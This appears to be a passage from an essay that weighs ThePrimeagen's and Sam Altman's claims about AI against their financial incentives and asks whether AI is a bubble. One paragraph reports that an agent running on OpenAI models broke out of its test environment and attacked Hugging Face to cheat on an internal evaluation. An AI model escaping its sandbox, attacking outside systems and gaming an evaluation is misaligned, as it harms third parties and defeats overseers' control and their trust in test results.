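Other projects are struggling to keep up. PHP's security team took four weeks to acknowledge the reports from Wiz. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Some of the others may be false alarms or may have been fixed without a record, so the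 ledger is a better measure of unfinished work than of danger.

Curl's maintainers eventually refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg wrote that within days they felt relieved and were working on features they had neglected. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign a contract and help pay for the work, but no company signed one.

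## Sam Altman, company incentives and talk of a bubble

Frontier labs gain customers and investment if people believe their claims that a new model is powerful or that AGI is close. Critics often argue that everyone should discount such claims for that reason. ThePrimeagen argued along these lines about Claude Mythos, suggesting that its publicity was a sales pitch to developers.

ThePrimeagen best explained how financial incentives weaken credibility when he was talking about himself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2025, Fridman asked whether he would recommend Kinesis, the maker of his ergonomic keyboard. ThePrimeagen answered that people would find his praise hard to believe because Kinesis sponsored him. In support of his praise, he added that he had used the keyboard before the sponsorship and had told the company when he asked for it that he would keep using the keyboard either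 way.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do a certain job. An independent tester would report success 90% of the time if the model can do the job and 10% of the time if it can't. That report is nine times as likely if the model can do the job, so it should raise the estimate from 20% to about 69%. A company with a product to sell might announce success 90% of the time if the model can do the job and 60% of the time if it can't, so its announcement should raise the estimate only to about 27%.

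A stronger motive to exaggerate would shrink the rise further, perhaps to nothing. It would not normally push the estimate below 20%, because the company would still be at least as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. Such a motive is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does not refute the claim.

### OpenAI and Altman on The Standup

Web searches found no statement by ThePrimeagen about Altman's AGI forecasts or about whether AI investment is a bubble. The Standup has discussed Altman at least twice, but searches found no transcripts, so what ThePrimeagen said is unknown.

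Play Podcasts dates the first of these episodes, "Scam Altman's Crypto Currency", to 22 January 2026. In it, DeVries explained Worldcoin to the other hosts. The project combines a cryptocurrency with a way of proving that someone is human. To join, a person has to let a device called an orb scan their iris, as The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Founder Launches Eyeball-Scanning Cryptocurrency* explains. Altman founded the project with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, according to a page on OpenAI's forum. DeVries also covered Worldcoin's pitch for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with AI supplying the money.

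Scam Economy's *Worldcoin Wants to Scan Your Eyeballs & Give You Crypto in Return*, a podcast episode with a reporter from Fortune, raises the criticism that Altman's OpenAI creates the problem his Worldcoin project claims to solve. Proof of humanity becomes more useful as AI gets better at passing for a person. Traders evidently thought the two ventures were connected. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Worldcoin's price swung with each development, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Worldcoin's price seesaws as saga of former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman consumes Silicon Valley*. Altman has a conflict of interest, but bots that pass for people are a nuisance regardless of who profits from addressing them.

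In the second episode, released on 27 February 2026, the hosts discussed a summit in India where Altman and Dario Amodei, on stage next to the prime minister, refused to hold hands. The episode description sums it up as "theater kid energy meets billion-dollar rivalry". The rivalry gives each man a reason to expose the other's exaggerations about a particular model, but neither has much reason to challenge the belief that AI in general will soon be enormously valuable, because both companies use that belief to raise money.

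An earlier episode, listed under 27 October 2025, includes about twelve minutes on a "GPT-5 Announcement". OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, but the episode also covers a chip that Apple unveiled in September, so the hosts may have been looking back at the launch or discussing a later announcement, such as the programming version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in mid-September.

One written remark by ThePrimeagen survives from the week of the launch. Walker (2025), in *ThePrimeagen on X*, copied a post in which ThePrimeagen dismissed somebody's claim to have ten thousand lines of code that were not full of bugs, writing, "There is literally no universe that this is true". Walker more usefully asked whether it was real production code. The post is about boasts of productivity, and treating it as ThePrimeagen's opinion of GPT-5 would be a stretch.

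### What Altman has said

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days would put it between 2030 and the end of 2032, so nobody can check the forecast yet. Lockwood, in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*, called it "a bit lofty" and took the essay to imply that frontier models will keep needing bigger and more expensive supercomputers. A forecast of superintelligence helps raise the money for them.

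In January 2025 Altman went further and wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". On Slashdot, a technology news site, one reader compared this to a snake-oil company announcing a panacea, and added that Altman's ownership stake depended on saying it. But Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. The reader's guess about his motive was apparently wrong, and in any case it did not show that OpenAI didn't know how to build AGI.

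Later that month, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman denied them and told people to cut their expectations "100x". His denial is compatible with his earlier statement, since a company can know how to build something without having built it.

Judging Altman by motive alone doesn't help anyone decide which of his statements to believe, because a cynic can explain the boast and the denial equally well, by saying that he boasts to attract money and denies rumours to make the next product look better. On its face, the denial deserves more trust than the boast because it disappointed people who were ready to believe in something grander.

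GPT-5 gave the critics a stronger case, because people could compare the promotion with the product. At the launch, Altman likened using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. OpenAI had also arranged publicity in advance. Willison (2025) disclosed that the company had invited him and four other developers to its headquarters for early access. They signed non-disclosure agreements and were paid to spend a couple of hours trying the models while a professional crew filmed them. One of the five was Theo Browne, who later argued with ThePrimeagen about agents. Payment does not make their opinions wrong, and readers can allow for it because Willison disclosed it, but a couple of hours is only enough time to form first impressions.

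A week after GPT-5's launch, sceptics were saying that it had not lived up to the hype. A panel on IBM's *Perplexity's bid for Chrome, Grok Imagine and GPT-5 check-in* discussed whether AI development was reaching a plateau. The sceptics had a point about the launch, but later benchmark results show that the plateau never came, so inferring weak technology from an oversold product would have led to a bad forecast.

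By July 2026, Altman was making larger claims again, saying that he was now thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI (Fortune, 2026). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an internal evaluation. Some people called the incident a marketing stunt, but that charge needed more support than the fact that OpenAI had something to sell. OpenAI might like to look powerful, but it was also admitting that it had lost control of an agent, and Hugging Face could check its own systems for an attack.

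Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported that in August 2026 Altman regretted having made AI seem "scary". On 1 December, *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reported on Altman's appearance with Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, at that company's conference, where Altman spoke of a "new renaissance". Amazon Web Services rents out computing power, so both men would benefit if the audience believed Altman. Even so, he was right about the rate of change.

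### Computing power and paid recommendations

ThePrimeagen said more to Fridman about the economics of AI than about the people who run the labs. He had doubts about computing power, both for large problems and for large numbers of users. A lab needs computing power to train a model and more each time the model answers. With a fixed number of chips, the more computing power each request takes, the fewer requests the lab can serve.

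The cost of each request has fallen very quickly. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Some of that drop may come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, but the same hardware can surely do far more of the work that ThePrimeagen had in mind.

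Capacity stayed short anyway, because people kept finding more for the models to do. A speaker on Metacast's *The AI Bubble Question* said OpenAI and Anthropic were short of computing power while earning record revenues. In January 2026 The Standup ran an episode on the soaring price of computer memory, which its description linked to demand from AI and the big cloud companies. ThePrimeagen was right to expect a squeeze, which has limited how much people can use the models but hasn't stopped the models from improving.

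His other economic worry, which he credited to DeVries, was that companies could pay for places in training data. He imagined someone asking a chatbot for the best woodworking tools, when a toolmaker could have paid the lab to give its material "a little bit extra learning". The lab might do this by showing the model that text more often or giving it more weight, which would make the model more likely to name the brand.

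This could work, since repetition affects what a model learns, but it would be a clumsy way to sell advertising. The lab would have to agree to the deal before training, and it could not easily promise how often the brand would come up or remove the preference when the contract ended. A hidden instruction to the chatbot, added whenever someone asked about tools, would be cheaper and easier to control. ThePrimeagen gave no example of a lab selling either kind of placement. The worry about secret payment is reasonable, but such a deal would probably not involve training data.

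### Is AI a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay much more for assets than the eventual profits will justify. A bubble can form even around excellent technology. The speaker on Metacast recalled that before Netflix and YouTube, people asked who would use fast internet connections. Many of the companies that laid the cables went bankrupt, but the cables turned out to be very useful.

Altman made the same distinction about a week after the GPT-5 launch, when he told a group of reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. The first remark carries some weight because his company depends on investors, so he had little to gain from saying it.

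In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, the programmer geohot (2026) says he is giddy about AI, which he has worked on for over a decade, but he thinks the labs will fail to capture the value it creates. If he is right, AI could succeed while the labs disappoint their investors. He had just set up a Linux computer by typing plain requests to GLM-5.2, an open model running on his own hardware, so no frontier lab earned anything from the work. He also rejects the message that people are about to fall hopelessly behind, much as ThePrimeagen did when he questioned Fridman about it.

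Falling costs add to the labs' difficulty. If prices follow costs down at Epoch AI's rate, customers will benefit but investors may not, because work that brings in $1 million this year will bring in about $77,000 next year. To keep its revenue, a lab would have to sell thirteen times as much of that work or build a better model that customers will pay more for.

So far, most companies that use AI have not seen it affect their profits. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share stayed flat while the models improved a great deal. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may be benefiting more.

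The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The construction boom is among the largest in US peacetime history, but most of the money goes on imports, which do not count towards American output. The accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. Presumably people spend more when their shares rise, and that half of the gain would disappear if the shares fell. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

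These figures are consistent with a bubble but don't establish one, because investors are paying for profits they expect years from now. They do make it risky to draw conclusions about the companies' prices from the quality of their models. It is just as risky to judge the models by the companies' prices, so a crash in AI shares would not show that ThePrimeagen had been right about what the models can do.

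### ThePrimeagen's own incentives

ThePrimeagen earns his living from an audience of programmers, many of whom would like to hear that their skills will keep their value. Doubt, like excitement, can attract attention. The charity freeCodeCamp, which teaches people to code, put "AI is overrated" in the headline of its interview with him. The podcast *The Standup* is a fairly small part of this business. Podstatus' *The Standup* (2026) lists 77 episodes by 9 October 2026 and ranks the podcast 129th among technology podcasts in Apple's US chart.

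He has a more direct interest in his advice about hard skills. Many of The Standup's descriptions promote Boot.dev, a site that teaches backend programming, as the best way to support him, and he makes courses for it. A beginner who decided programming was obsolete would have no reason to sign up.

Some of his sponsors give him the opposite incentive. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored at least nine episodes between June 2025 and April 2026, including the one with the hosts' predictions for 2026. Several CodeRabbit advertisements appeal to sceptics by calling the product "an actually useful application of AI". Bolt, an AI tool that builds apps from written requests, sponsored other episodes and held a hackathon award ceremony on his Twitch channel.

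In March 2025 ThePrimeagen told Fridman that he had only ever really promoted Kinesis and disliked how people online shill for one product after another. He was happier selling coffee because it couldn't ruin anyone's startup. By June The Standup was carrying advertisements for software. Listeners have good reason to check what he says about code-review tools and programming courses. They can run CodeRabbit on code with known bugs, or compare how well people with and without programming skills work with an agent.
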